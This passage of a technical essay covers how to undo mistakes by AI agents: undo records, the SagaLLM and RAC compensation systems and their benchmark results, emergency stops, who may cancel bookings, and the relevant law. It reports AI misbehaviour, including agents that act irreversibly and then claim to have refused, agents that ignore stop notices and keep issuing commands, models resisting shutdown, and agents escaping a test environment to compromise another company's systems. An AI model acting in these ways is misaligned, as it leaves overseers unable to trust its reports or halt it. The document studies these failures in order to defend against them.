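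The hardest effects to trace are those that a call sets off in other systems. Many services send automatic notifications when a record changes, and other programs act on them. Suppose an agent adds an employee to a company's personnel system by mistake. The payroll provider opens an account, a supplier ships a laptop and the building's security firm prints a pass. The agent's runtime has a record only of its one call to the personnel system, not of the three actions that followed.

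Deleting the employee's record might leave all three running, because the other systems may have no instructions for handling a deleted record. If the personnel system has an operation for cancelling a hire, it is better to use that, since it is more likely to notify the same systems. Even then, the laptop may already have shipped. The operator needs a list of the systems that receive notifications, and someone has to check those systems after a reversal.

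Calendar invitations have the same problem on a small scale. CJ Combs, a consultant, told IT Brew that a scheduling agent he had helped deploy might set up a meeting with the wrong person, so he made it ask for confirmation first. If the wrong invitation has already gone out, the runtime can delete the meeting. But Google Calendar's API allows it to do so without notifying the guests, and a guest who uses another calendar program might still turn up.

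### What to record for each tool

In the same article, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends using fixed scripts for critical tasks and having each script create an "undo file". This file describes the original state or the exact operation that would restore it. For a call to another company, the runtime also needs to know how long that operation will be available, what it costs and who has to agree:

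| Tool call | Reversing call | Deadline | Cost | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the hotel | Cancel, using the booking reference | 24 hours before arrival | $50 | The hotel's, given in advance in its terms |
| Email the client | None after release | When the runtime releases it | None before release | Nobody's before release |
| Move a file to Google Drive's trash | Restore it | 30 days | None | Nobody's |
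| Publish an npm package | Withdraw it | 72 hours, with exceptions | The version number | npm's, under its published rules |
| Offer a venue $2,000 | Withdraw the offer | When the venue accepts | Usually none | Nobody's before acceptance |

The developer fills in this record once for each tool, and the runtime adds the details of each call. For the hotel, the runtime converts "24 hours before arrival" to "Monday, 15:00, Rome time", because a recovery program can't work out the deadline if the booking is missing. The runtime should also save the terms that applied when the booking was made, since the hotel may change them later. *Always-On Agents* adds that an agent's outside commitments must stay traceable to the record that authorised them. That record also helps to show who is entitled to cancel a booking and who should pay the fee.

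The consent column should distinguish agreement a company has already given from agreement someone still has to ask for. A hotel that advertises cancellation for $50 has agreed in advance, so a program can cancel the room at night. If the client needs the hotel to waive its rules, a person probably has to call the manager.

A deadline also has to leave time for people to react. Let $D$ be the time the provider allows, $t_n$ the time it takes to notice the mistake, $t_d$ the time to decide what to do and $t_r$ the time the reversal takes. The margin is

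$$W = D - (t_n + t_d + t_r).$$

If $W$ is zero or less, the operator should treat the call as irreversible, whatever the provider promises. Suppose a supervisor needs 45 seconds to notice and read a wrong email. Gmail's 30-second delay then leaves a margin below −15 seconds, so the email should pass a gate before it is sent. If a team reviews its agent's publications once a day and needs two hours to decide, npm's 72-hour window leaves a margin of about 46 hours.

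This record would also be useful before anything goes wrong. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a policy engine that can respond to an agent's action in six ways, including rolling back a committed effect. To choose rollback sensibly, the engine would need to check that the effect has a reversing call and that the deadline hasn't passed.

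### What to do when reversal is impossible

If someone has learned something false, the operator can send a correction, which should explain what was wrong, what is true now and what the reader should do. "The hotel has cancelled your room, but you still have your flight on Tuesday" is more useful to a client than "Please disregard our previous message". The operator should send the correction to everyone who received the original and ask them to pass it on to anyone they forwarded the original to.

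If someone may be harmed without knowing it, the operator should notify them while they can still protect themselves. They may have no other way to find out. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed three organisations' systems without permission, and the two organisations it was able to reach had not detected the activity. Notice can also be a legal duty. If an agent sends personal data to the wrong person, EU data protection law may require the company responsible to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, if feasible.

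If someone has learned a password, a door code or the link to a private meeting, the operator can replace it, because its only value is the access it gives. The client's medical history can't be replaced. The operator can ask the hotel to delete the email and confirm that it has done so, but the staff will still know what they read.

If someone has acted on a message and lost money, the operator can pay for the loss. In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought tickets and took the trip, but the airline refused the discount because its rules didn't allow claims after travel. Correcting the chatbot's answer could no longer help him. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information and ordered it to pay him about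 C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Payment works best for losses that have a price. If the client bought a $90 theatre ticket because of a wrong confirmation, $90 roughly covers the loss, but no sum would fully compensate her for missing a funeral because of a wrong email.

Corrections, notices and payments can also be irreversible. Suppose the recovery program emails the client that it has cancelled her trip, and the airline then rejects the cancellation. She now has two wrong emails and may miss her flight. The program should wait for each company's answer before it writes to her, or tell her which answers are still missing.

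## Whether the model or fixed code should carry out the recovery

The recovery program that cancels the client's trip could be ordinary code or the language model that booked the trip. The argument for using the model is that nobody can write a reversal for every situation in advance. Suppose the hotel's system rejects the cancellation and returns a message saying to contact reception. Code that can only call the cancellation tool has to stop there, but a model can read the message, find reception's address and write to them.

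The argument for fixed code is that it works through the whole list of reversals every time. A model that gets each reversal right 95 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, completes ten without an error only about 60 percent of the time. A model can also be wrong about what it has already done. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents know when not to act, describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. An operator who relied on that claim would not know there was anything to undo.

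Fixed code also repeats its mistakes reliably. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule that retries a tool call up to three times after any error. On five tasks whose services couldn't recognise a repeated request, they let the first call succeed but dropped the reply. The rule caused a duplicate in all 400 trials.

Researchers faced this choice before agents ran on language models. In a 2005 paper cited by Perera and colleagues, Unruh and others argued that a multi-agent system often can't restore full consistency after a failure and should aim for an acceptable state instead. Their agents combined retries with compensation and passed the problem on if recovery failed, but developers had to write most of the recovery logic. *Building more robust multi-agent systems using a log-based approach* (Unruh, Bailey and Ramamohanarao, 2009) described a default recovery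 method built into the infrastructure. The method used a log of the agents' actions, along with domain-specific facts that developers declared.

### SagaLLM

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, give much more of the work to language models. In their example, a traveller wants to visit Berlin and Cologne from San Francisco for at most $5,000. People draw up the itinerary and approve it, and the system does the rest:

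1. A model turns the itinerary into a workflow of five bookings: the flight out, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and the flight home.
2. For each booking, the model defines one agent to make it and another to reverse it, along with what each must log.
3. The system checks the workflow, including the compensations, and revises it until it passes.
4. As the bookings proceed, a separate validation agent checks each one's inputs and result. It might check that the total is still under $5,000, or that the hotel nights cover the whole stay.
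5. If a check fails, the system runs the compensations in the usual reverse order (last-in-first-out). It then replans the affected part of the trip, and returns to a person only if it can't satisfy the constraints.

Chang and Geng keep the validator separate because models are poor at finding their own errors and lose track of earlier details in long conversations. Their experiments provide better evidence of these weaknesses than of the benefits of a separate validator. In March 2025, they gave four models planning puzzles from their own benchmark, REALM-Bench. In one puzzle, friends are travelling to a wedding when an accident triples travel times near the airport at 1:00 p.m. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had one friend, Pat, set off for the airport at 1:05, although he had already reached it at 12:40. An agent that made a similar mistake while recovering the client's trip might book a hotel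 she already had.

SagaLLM uses a formula for such delays. If a drive normally takes $T_{\text{total}}$ minutes, $T_{\text{elapsed}}$ minutes have passed, and traffic multiplies the remaining time by $M$, the drive now takes

$$T_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{elapsed}} + M\,(T_{\text{total}} - T_{\text{elapsed}}).$$

Pat is 10 minutes into a 40-minute drive back from the airport. If the accident is still ahead of him, the remaining 30 minutes will triple, and the whole drive will take $10 + 3 \times 30 = 100$ minutes. Ordinary code can do this arithmetic as long as it has a reliable record of when Pat left and where he is, which the models in the experiment failed to keep.

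The paper illustrates SagaLLM's advantages with worked cases and gives no success rates. It says only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but it also calls OpenAI o1's plan feasible, and in that plan everyone arrives in time for the photographs. The cases tested schedules, so they don't show how well SagaLLM would cancel an actual booking.

### RAC

Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), the system by Perera and colleagues, leaves the agent as it is and puts a recovery layer around its tool calls. This layer logs every call and its outcome. If a call fails, the layer tries three things in order:

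1. Retry the call, with pauses between attempts, unless the error looks permanent.
2. Ask a model for an alternative tool and run it.
3. Roll back. The layer rebuilds the sequence of calls from the log and runs the compensating action for each, starting with the newest.

After a recovery, RAC adds a summary to the text the agent works from. In the paper's example, one agent changes the flight and hotel in a reservation, and another charges a fee for the change. If the hotel change fails permanently, RAC reverses the flight change, and the second agent can see from the summary that it shouldn't charge the fee. Perera and colleagues believe the agents coped better with harder problems because they didn't have to work out the recovery themselves.

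RAC's retry could leave the client with two cars, because a lost reply can look like a temporary error and the retry procedure in the paper has no idempotency key. The rollback can also undo too much, because RAC reverses everything. If no car were available anywhere, it would cancel the flight and hotel, although the client might happily take a taxi. Perera and colleagues leave partial rollback to future work.

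Another weakness of the paper's pseudocode is that the rollback ends with an error report if a compensation fails. If the hotel cancellation failed, the flight would stay booked too, because RAC wouldn't have reached it yet. The flight doesn't depend on the hotel, so it would be better to cancel it anyway and report only the hotel as unresolved.

### Declaring which tool reverses which

In RAC, the rule that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight" can come from three sources. The developer can declare the pair in the code that sets up the agent, and specify that the booking's confirmation reference goes into the cancellation. The tool's maker can declare the pair in the tool's description. Or a model can guess it from the available tools.

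RAC extends the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents discover tools, by adding a field to tool descriptions called "x-compensation-tool", which names another tool on the same server. The tool description seems a good place for this information, because an airline knows how to cancel its own bookings and has to write the declaration only once for every agent that uses the tool. But the field holds only a name, so it can't include the hotel's $50 fee or its cancellation deadline. A model also still has to work out which details to pass to the cancellation tool, unless someone has declared those too. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites a separate specification and registry of reversibility classes for agent actions.

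Developers also need to know which declaration takes priority if two conflict. The RAC paper describes both orders, with RAC checking the tool's description first in one passage and the developer's code first in another. Suppose the hotel's description names a general cancellation tool that charges $50, but the travel company has a contract that lets it cancel for free through another tool. The developer's declaration should take priority, because the hotel's general description can't cover every customer's contract.

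Guessing saves developers work but can go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. If the travel company has one tool that cancels a booking and another that deletes the booking's record, a model might choose the second. The company's database would then look clean while the hotel still expected the client. A safer method is to have a model draft the pairs and a person approve them before anyone uses the agent. Kang and colleagues designed POLAR, the system that grades actions by reversibility, to ignore any relation drafted by a model until someone approves it.

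Perera and colleagues call RAC deterministic, but this describes only part of it:

| Part of the recovery | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|
| Record of what has happened | Log | Log |
| Which tool reverses a call | A model decides | Declared, or a model guesses |
| Which details the reversal needs | A model decides | Declared, or a model guesses |
| Order of the reversals | Newest first, in code a model generated | Newest first, in fixed code |

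### RAC and SagaLLM in tests

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with two versions of an ordinary LangGraph agent, one of which was prompted to recover from failures. They ran each problem three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. RAC used guessed pairs except where otherwise noted in the paper.

On τ²-bench, the benchmark of customer-service tasks, a run counted as a success if the agent completed the task or declined it without leaving side effects:

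| Area | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | Not reported | 100% | 99% |

On the telecom tasks, SagaLLM completed only 2 percent and succeeded on the rest by declining them, whereas RAC completed 99 percent, a large difference that the scores don't show. RAC also used more computing, at about 176,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) compared with 100,000 for SagaLLM.

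The team also used five REALM-Bench problems whose descriptions listed the possible failures in advance. The ordinary agent solved all five in every run, so these results provide no evidence that it needed a recovery system. They do show that planning for every failure can use many tokens. SagaLLM used between 52,000 and 250,000 tokens per problem, while RAC used between 9,000 and 33,000. The paper's results for RAC aren't fully consistent, since one table reports three successes out of three on a Thanksgiving dinner problem and another reports one.

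Three added problems contained failures that the description didn't mention. In the first, machines in a workshop broke down temporarily, so the agent only had to retry. In the second, they broke down for good. In the third, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. The team later repeated these tests with GPT-5.4, a stronger reasoning model. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4:

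| Problem | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown | 0, then 0 | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | 0, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 2, then 0 | 3, then 3 |
| Group booking | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 2, then 0 |

The group booking is the closest of these to the client's half-finished trip. It should be easy, since the agent only has to cancel two flights. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with the weaker model and in none with the stronger one. Its lead over SagaLLM could easily be due to chance, because RAC would do better in about a third of such comparisons if both systems succeeded half the time. Perera and colleagues suspect that hallucinations explain the worse results with GPT-5.4, but say that firm conclusions need more data.

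RAC also recorded 15 compensations in the group booking, although only two flights needed cancelling. A wrong guess about which tool to use may have contributed. The team reports testing RAC with manually declared pairs on both breakdown problems, but not on the group booking. That test would be the most useful comparison, because it would show whether declaring that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight" is enough to make the rollback reliable.

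The results for the permanent breakdown give some support to the other side. The ordinary agent went from no successes to three when it switched to GPT-5.4, without any recovery layer. In a further test on the same problem, without limits on tokens or planning, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of planning, made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before giving up. This wastes only computing time in a simulated workshop, but if an agent booked and cancelled the client's hotel ten times, she would owe $500 in fees.

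The comparison with SagaLLM needs particular caution because SagaLLM's published code failed when Perera and colleagues ran it. They wrote to SagaLLM's developers, received no answer and repaired the code themselves, adding the start of the automated phase, improving the prompts and fixing errors in the generated code. They have published the repaired version so that others can check it, but the results still compare RAC with a rival system that RAC's own developers repaired. Their claims about RAC's advantage also vary. In the paper, they report that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better, or more, in time and tokens on complex problems, but their abstract on the conference website gives the figure as 10 times or more.

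Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation registry on τ²-bench. It raised the average score in 7 of 18 pairings of model and area. The two models that scored highest on airline tasks without the registry did worse with it in all three areas. These results may not hold for SagaLLM itself, and the score measures completed tasks, so it could miss a benefit from cleaner recovery. Still, they suggest that adding recovery machinery to a capable agent can interfere with ordinary work.

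### An email with no counterpart

Suppose the agent emails the client as soon as the hotel confirms, and the car request then fails permanently. RAC treats a tool with no known compensation as having no side effects, so it skips the email and cancels the hotel and the flight. It then reports a completed rollback, even though the client still has an email confirming the trip.

A wrongly guessed compensation could be worse. If the agent has a tool for deleting emails, the model might choose it as the compensation for sending one. RAC would then delete the copy in the sender's mailbox and mark the email as compensated, and whoever had to correct the mistake would no longer have the original text.

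Perera and colleagues defend their assumption with the example of a command that prints text. Printing can't be undone, and if RAC raised an error for every such command, it would interfere with a lot of harmless work. That is a fair objection to raising an error, but RAC could let the call run and list it in the rollback report as "not reversed". For the trip, the report would then include the email's recipient and time, and a person or a model could write the correction. Developers could label tools that only read data, so that calls such as weather lookups don't fill up the report. As future work, the paper suggests letting users configure what happens or asking a model whether a tool has side effects.

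### Newer models and lost replies

Sah and colleagues tested two models from 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. They ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault, to separate failed recoveries from tasks the agent couldn't do anyway. The models completed 79 percent of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When a service carried out a call but its reply got lost, and the runtime simply retried, the models recovered in only 21 percent of the cases they could otherwise solve.

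Once every service recognised repeated requests, the agents recovered in 97 percent of cases and caused no duplicates. In most of the remaining failures, the model returned an empty or invalid response before it had called any tool. By contrast, a local log of past calls barely helped when the runtime couldn't check with the service what had happened and had no reversals to run. For the client's rental car, a better model would therefore do little to make up for a rental company that doesn't accept idempotency keys.

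Faults in the middle of a change were much harder to recover from. On four tasks where a call had made only some of its changes, retrying never worked, with or without keys. Checking the service's state before retrying raised the recovery rate to 26 percent, but all the successes came from a single task. In another task, an interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked the next attempt, and the fixed procedure had no step for removing it. A model with permission to inspect the folder might well have found the file and deleted it, though it would first have had to confirm that the original command was no longer running, since deleting a lock that is still in use can corrupt the data. Improvisation helps most in situations like this, because few developers will have written a reversal for every half-finished state.

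These tests don't establish how well newer models unwind a whole task. Sah and colleagues didn't test faults that occur during compensation, and they left sagas out of the comparison because the tools had no registered reversals.

### When the client changes her mind

A model that carries out a recovery also has to understand what the client still wants. Zou, Miao and colleagues tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), using 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop, a forum and a map. They interrupted each task, by default 60 percent of the way through, with a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or retracted a detail.

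A retraction here means that the user drops a condition, as when the client says that her hotel doesn't need a pool after all. The agent didn't have to cancel anything. For comparison, the team ran the same tasks without the message and judged both sets of runs by what the user finally wanted:

| Model | Successes without the message, out of 165 | Successes with the message, out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
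| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 27 | 49 |
| Qwen3 | 33 | 47 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21 | 32 |

These totals follow the definitions in the paper's main text because the caption to the detailed results swaps two labels. The message helped every model, but even the best one failed almost half the tasks. Opus 4.5 failed six tasks that it had completed without the message, and Mistral Large 3 failed ten such tasks. All six models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

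One of the paper's examples shows how such a failure can look like success. An agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user gave it a new starting point. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the new starting point but left the old one in the website's form, so it reported times for the wrong route. If the client asked to cancel only her hotel, an agent could likewise agree but leave the booking in place. The runtime should therefore check the booking's status with the hotel rather than rely on the model's reply.

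### Dividing the work

A model can take part in recovery without controlling all of it. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent has a tool for requesting a rollback and must give a reason for each request. The tool can't change anything directly, so the model judges when an approach has failed but can't improvise the reversal. STRATUS lets a model carry out the reversal too, but only from its recorded stack of actions.

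For the client's trip, fixed code should keep the log, look up the car and cancel the bookings with the tools developers have declared. These steps are predictable, and forgetting one could cost the client $300. A model should take over when the declared reversal fails or doesn't exist. It could write to the hotel's reception or draft a correction to a wrong email.

Any recovery step the model proposes is a new action with side effects, so it should go through the same log and gate as the original task. The runtime should also limit how many attempts the model can make and how much it can spend, because a model that keeps replanning can do more damage than the original failure. If the model can't find a solution within those limits, a person should get the log and take over.

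## Whether a stop should wait for the wind-down, and who may carry it out

Recovery takes time, and something has to keep running until it finishes. In the trip, the rental company's confirmation came 12 seconds after the stop, and the cancellations took about another 12 seconds. A grace period of that length has almost no downside if the agent is sound, and it leaves less to clean up. But if the agent is working against the people who run it, the grace period gives it time to book, pay for or send something else.

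Suppose waiting saves an amount $S$, the agent could do harm $H$ during the wait, and $p$ is the probability that it would. Waiting is worthwhile only if

$$S > pH.$$

If waiting for the rental company's answer saves the client from paying $120 for a car she doesn't need, and the agent can spend up to $6,000 on her card, waiting is not worth the risk once $p$ exceeds 2 percent.

But $H$ depends on what the agent can still do during the wait. If the runtime refuses every new call from the model, as in the drain procedure, the agent can't spend the $6,000, no matter how long the runtime waits for the rental company. An operator can therefore cut off the model at once and still let the runtime finish. The remaining danger comes from calls already in flight and from anything the agent can do without going through the runtime.

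### Maintenance, mistakes and suspicion

How long to wait, and who should clean up, depends on why someone stopped the agent:

| Reason for the stop | Model | Calls in flight | Credentials | Who cleans up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance | Pauses and resumes later | Wait for them | Stay valid | The same runtime or its replacement |
| The agent has made a mistake | Stops at once | Wait for them | Stay with the runtime | Fixed code, then a person |
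| The agent may be acting against its operators | Stops at once | Don't wait | Revoke the agent's | A separate program or a person |

If the stop is for maintenance, the client still wants her trip, so there may be nothing to undo. If only the confirmation email is left, the engineer can reasonably let the agent send it before restarting the server.

Suppose instead that the agent has booked the hotel for the wrong week. The car request is still worth waiting for, but the model shouldn't decide what to cancel, since it may still be using the wrong dates. Catching such mistakes early also helps. Perez cites a study in which a monitor detected about 95 percent of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. An operator who stops the agent that early may have nothing to reverse.

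If the agent has started sending clients' passport details to an unknown address, the $120 car hardly matters. The operator should revoke the agent's credentials, cut its network connection and accept not knowing the outcome of the car request for now. If the agent could run commands on the same machine as the runtime, the runtime may be unreliable too, because the agent could have altered the program that is supposed to refuse its calls. Some models have resisted being shut down in controlled tests.

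Whoever stops a hostile agent may not be able to wind down its work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. At the point when it stopped them, Hugging Face couldn't have asked the agents' operator for a log of what they had done elsewhere.

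In the first minute, an operator often can't tell a mistake from an attack, since an email to the wrong address could be either. It makes sense to start with the step that is easiest to reverse. Freezing the model causes a short delay, while revoking credentials could make the runtime miss a cancellation deadline, and cancelling bookings incurs fees. But if the agent may have a way around the runtime, freezing the model isn't enough, and the operator should revoke the agent's credentials immediately.

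### Asking an agent to stop

An operator could also ask the agent itself to stop and leave things tidy. This requires no control over the runtime, so even the owner of a server the agent is using could do it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether agents comply. Each agent logged in to a server and chose its own commands to check the disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. After the first or second command, the test delivered a notice telling the agent to issue no more commands and report what it had done. In half the trials, the notice appeared at the end of the command's output, where a server could put it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the agent's conversation.

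None of the agents stopped in 40 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the check. They never mentioned the notice when it was in the command output and always did when it was in the conversation, though they tended to finish the task before mentioning it. These commands only read data, so continuing did no harm, but a trip-booking agent that made two more calls after a stop could have booked the car and emailed the client.

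In a repeat of the test with the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. The samples are small and these models are no longer current, so the rates are weak evidence of how today's agents behave. But the models differed enough that an operator shouldn't rely on cooperation without testing the particular model.

Munirathinam also tested a program that scans every tool result for the notice and ends the agent's loop when it finds one. On a simulated task with six models, the program stopped the agent in all 120 trials. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the model gets no further turn once the program finds the notice, and Munirathinam presents it as a check of the engineering. When the agents decided for themselves whether to stop, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials and took 195 further actions in total. In 60 trials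 without a notice, the program never stopped an agent.

The program can find the notice only in a tool result, so this method doesn't work while the agent is still waiting for the rental company. A runtime therefore also needs a stop command that works while a tool is busy.

### What a stopped agent may still do

Munirathinam's notice follows a published format with rules for the agent's response. After a halt, the agent may take only the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state, and an unfinished task is no reason to continue. An agent that has written half of a settings file could restore the old version so that the server still starts, but an agent booking a trip couldn't book the car just because the trip needs one.

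The notice also gives a reason code, such as an operator's request, a freeze on changes, an exceeded budget or a suspected compromise. This would help the runtime choose between finishing the trip and cancelling it. But if the operator suspects the agent, only the runtime should see the reason, because it would warn the agent.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) defines safe behaviour after a stop in more detail. The benchmark places agents in simulated workplaces, and 67 of its 1,072 scenarios are about interruption. In these, someone orders a stop before a queued operation runs, for example on a medication dispenser or a warehouse vehicle. A simulated user then presses the agent to continue, perhaps by saying the work is nearly done.

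An agent passes if all it does is check the status of the work, hold or cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint, report what it has done, or ask whether it may resume. It fails if it runs the queued operations before pausing, publishes results, resumes without permission, or agrees to stop but keeps making calls that continue the work. By this standard, the trip-booking agent could report that the flight and hotel are booked, but not send the client her confirmation.

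According to one of the four models that judged the results, the 12 agents failed these scenarios 12.3 percent of the time on average. Llama-3.3-70B accounted for most of this, with a failure rate of 91 percent, while no other agent exceeded 25 percent. That includes GPT-4o-mini, which never stopped in Munirathinam's tests. The difference may be because a stop order is easier to notice as part of a described workplace than at the end of a list of running programs. The judgments are also uncertain, since pairs of people who labelled a sample from the whole benchmark as safe or unsafe agreed on only 80 percent of the cases.

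Neither set of rules clearly lets a stopped agent cancel a confirmed booking. Jia and colleagues count only operations still in the queue as safe to cancel. Cancelling the client's hotel changes something outside the agent, and it is far more than a minimal step if the booking is doing no harm. These rules therefore leave compensation to someone other than the stopped agent.

### Who may cancel the hotel

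Cancelling the hotel booking requires access to the hotel's system, and an emergency stop may take that access away. Suppose an operator revokes the agent's key at 5:50 p.m., and the hotel's cancellation fee rises from $50 to $300 at six. If nobody else has a key, revoking the agent's key costs the client $250.

This conflict doesn't arise if the runtime keeps the key and the model never sees it, because the operator can then freeze the model without revoking anything. But if the key may have leaked, or the operator no longer trusts the runtime, the authority to cancel has to come from somewhere else.

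In Tallam's architecture for governing agents, permission to do something includes permission to reverse it. A rule that allows an action while some condition holds also allows the compensating action if the condition later stops holding. For example, a rule might let the agent book a hotel as long as the client wants the trip. If she calls it off, the same rule lets the agent cancel the booking. Actions that nobody can compensate for, such as sending an email, need explicit permission in advance. The person who approves the booking can consider the cancellation at the same time, and nobody has to approve it later.

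The difficulty is that permissions expire. In Tallam's model, authority passes along a chain, for instance from the client to the agent and from the agent to a helper program. If $\tau_i$ is the time limit on a permission at one link, the limit at the next link must satisfy

$$\tau_{i+1} \leq \tau_i.$$

Suppose the client gives the agent one hour of authority to arrange the trip. A recovery program that gets its authority from the agent loses it within the same hour, even if the hotel accepts cancellations until Monday. For long tasks, Tallam proposes that a controller renew permissions at intervals, so something would have to keep renewing the right to cancel after the agent has stopped.

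An operator who suspects an agent must also stop any helpers the agent has already authorised. Tallam's model judges a delegated permission by what the agent held when it passed the permission on, so a helper can keep using its permission until it expires, even after the operator takes away the agent's own rights. The architecture's working prototype covers only the core that evaluates the rules, and its tests don't measure how well compensation would work.

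Zhang takes a stricter view. Zhang's runtime, Agent libOS, has no function for compensation, but Zhang writes that a future one would have to be a new operation with its own authority and audit record. Under the runtime's existing rules, an operation can run only if a live process requests it, holds the specific permission, stays within the limits of its task and budget, and has any approval the policy requires. A killed agent is no longer a live process, so another process would have to cancel the hotel. Restoring the agent from a checkpoint wouldn't get around this, because the restored copy doesn't regain revoked permissions.

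Separate authorisation is safer when the agent is under suspicion. If permission to book automatically included permission to cancel, a hostile agent could claim that the client had called off her trip and cancel bookings she still wanted. But separate authorisation adds delay, since somebody has to approve the cancellation while the deadline approaches. Agent libOS also treats a limited-use permission as used if the outcome of the call is unknown. If the hotel's reply to a cancellation got lost, a program with permission for one attempt would need a new approval to try again.

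A third option is a separate recovery service that the operator sets up before any agent starts work. The service would have its own key and get its authority directly from the company, so it wouldn't be affected if the agent's key or permissions were revoked or expired. It could look up and cancel bookings listed in the runtime's log and pay cancellation fees up to a set limit, but it couldn't book anything or write to clients. Because it would run fixed code, a hostile agent couldn't change its behavior by sending it instructions.

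Whether the recovery service can be limited to lookups and cancellations depends partly on the providers. A hotel may issue only one kind of key, which can both book and cancel. The operator could then put a small program between the recovery service and the hotel's system. The program would hold the key and forward only lookups and cancellations.

The service could still do damage by cancelling trips that clients want. If every stop triggered the service automatically, anyone who could stop an agent could get a client's flight cancelled. Perez describes a real agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The right to freeze an agent should therefore be separate from the right to undo its work. Many people can have the right to freeze an agent, since an unnecessary freeze usually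 causes a delay of only a few minutes. Far fewer should be able to order cancellations, and the service should verify who they are.

A safety system can also become a target. In 2017, as Perez recounts, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant built to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. Similarly, an agent that could edit the recovery service's list could make the service cancel other clients' rooms. The service should read a log that the agent can't change, and check with the hotel that each booking came from the agent's account during the task.

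### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the source of the "halt in a safe state" requirement, gives the people overseeing a high-risk system the power to interrupt it. The Act also requires organisations using such a system to suspend it when they have reason to think it presents a risk. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order the suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may start again.

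The words "safe state" seem to favour a controlled stop over simply ending the process. But they describe the state of the system, and a trip-booking agent can stop cleanly and still leave its client with two unwanted bookings. That agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that approves loans might, and it could leave a money transfer half finished.

Older safety rules are more specific. IEC 60204-1, a standard for industrial machinery, distinguishes cutting power immediately from making a controlled stop and then cutting power. For an agent, the operator could apply the immediate stop to the model and the controlled one to the runtime. Under US workplace law, a court order that halts an operation because of imminent danger can't exclude the people needed to end the work "in a safe and orderly manner". A similar rule for agents would let a recovery service keep its key when an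 authority orders the operator to cut off the agent.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The lack of preservation rules matters for recovery, because an operator who wipes a suspect agent's machine may destroy the only copy of the client's booking references. South Korea's law on intelligent information services provides for an "emergency shutdown", but only at an agency's request. In the United States, a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was before Congress from July 2026, but by early October Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI systems.

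Governments can cause a sudden stop without such a law. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access didn't return until 1 July. An agent using either model that day could have lost it mid-task, whatever grace period the agent's operator had set. A recovery procedure that relied on the same model would have failed too, but fixed code could still have cancelled the hotel booking.

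According to Perez, existing law also does not address the effects that remain after a successful stop. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants stay down after the agent is halted, and capacity takes several days to return. Perez therefore proposes that the law also require ways to contain and repair harm when a stop fails or comes too late. A company that runs booking agents, for example, could have to record every booking and maintain a working way to cancel it after the agent has lost access.
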